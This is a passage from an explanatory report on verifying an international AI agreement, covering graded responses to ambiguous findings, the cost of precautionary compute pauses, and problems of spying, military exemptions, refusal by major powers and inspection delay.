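Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous findings, in roughly increasing order of severity:

1. A request for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. A focused investigation, in which inspectors check the suspicious site more often or interview more of its staff.
3. More intrusive checks, such as letting people read code that normally only automated tests would examine.
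4. A precautionary pause, during which the owner switches off some or all of its chips.
5. A partial penalty, or a penalty imposed with some probability, so that nobody can safely combine many small ambiguous violations into a large one.

The first three can clear an innocent owner, and because they are inconvenient, they give owners a reason to keep good records. A pause costs more but is affordable. The example cluster cost $3.5 billion, so if the chips last four years, two idle weeks would waste about $34 million, or 1% of that cost, plus any lost business. The agreement could compensate owners whose explanations turned out to be true.

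### Spying, exemptions, refusal and delay

Governments have good reason to fear that inspectors will spy on them. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Cankaya assumes that the inspecting government will try to steal models, code and data, and designs the system to prevent this. Even if the system worked perfectly, inspectors would learn where a secret building was, which is valuable to anyone who might later want to attack it.

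Governments may insist on exempting military sites. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, sees severe political barriers to checking the use of AI in weapons. A complete exemption would let any covert project avoid inspection by moving to a military base. A fixed allowance would carry less risk. If each government could keep 10,000 H100-equivalents unchecked, for example, any secret site beyond that total would need a sealed declaration and an inspection. But that many chips could still train a 10²⁶ FLOP model within a year.

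A powerful government could also refuse. The United States and China can both veto binding action by the UN Security Council, and neither is as easy to isolate as North Korea was. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A, the proposed deal between the two countries, has no actual decision procedures. If the agreement let the technical body announce a missed deadline without a vote, at least neither country could veto that finding. The agreement could then allow other members to stop selling chips to the offender or to suspend their own obligations. Those measures might persuade a government that depended on foreign chips, but they would have less effect on one that made its own.

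Delay is a problem even when the accused cooperates. A training run may go undetected until its final weeks, and its owner could finish it before inspectors arrive. A finished model with a trillion parameters of one byte each would fit on a one-terabyte drive, which an employee could carry out in a pocket.

An automatic pause at the first notice would prevent this, but it would also shut down many innocent sites. Day 4 might be a better time, if the owner had offered no explanation or had said the work was classified. The technical body could confirm the pause without entering the building, because the meter that revealed the 130 megawatts would also show the load disappear. The body could not stop the owner from taking the partly trained model to another site and continuing there.
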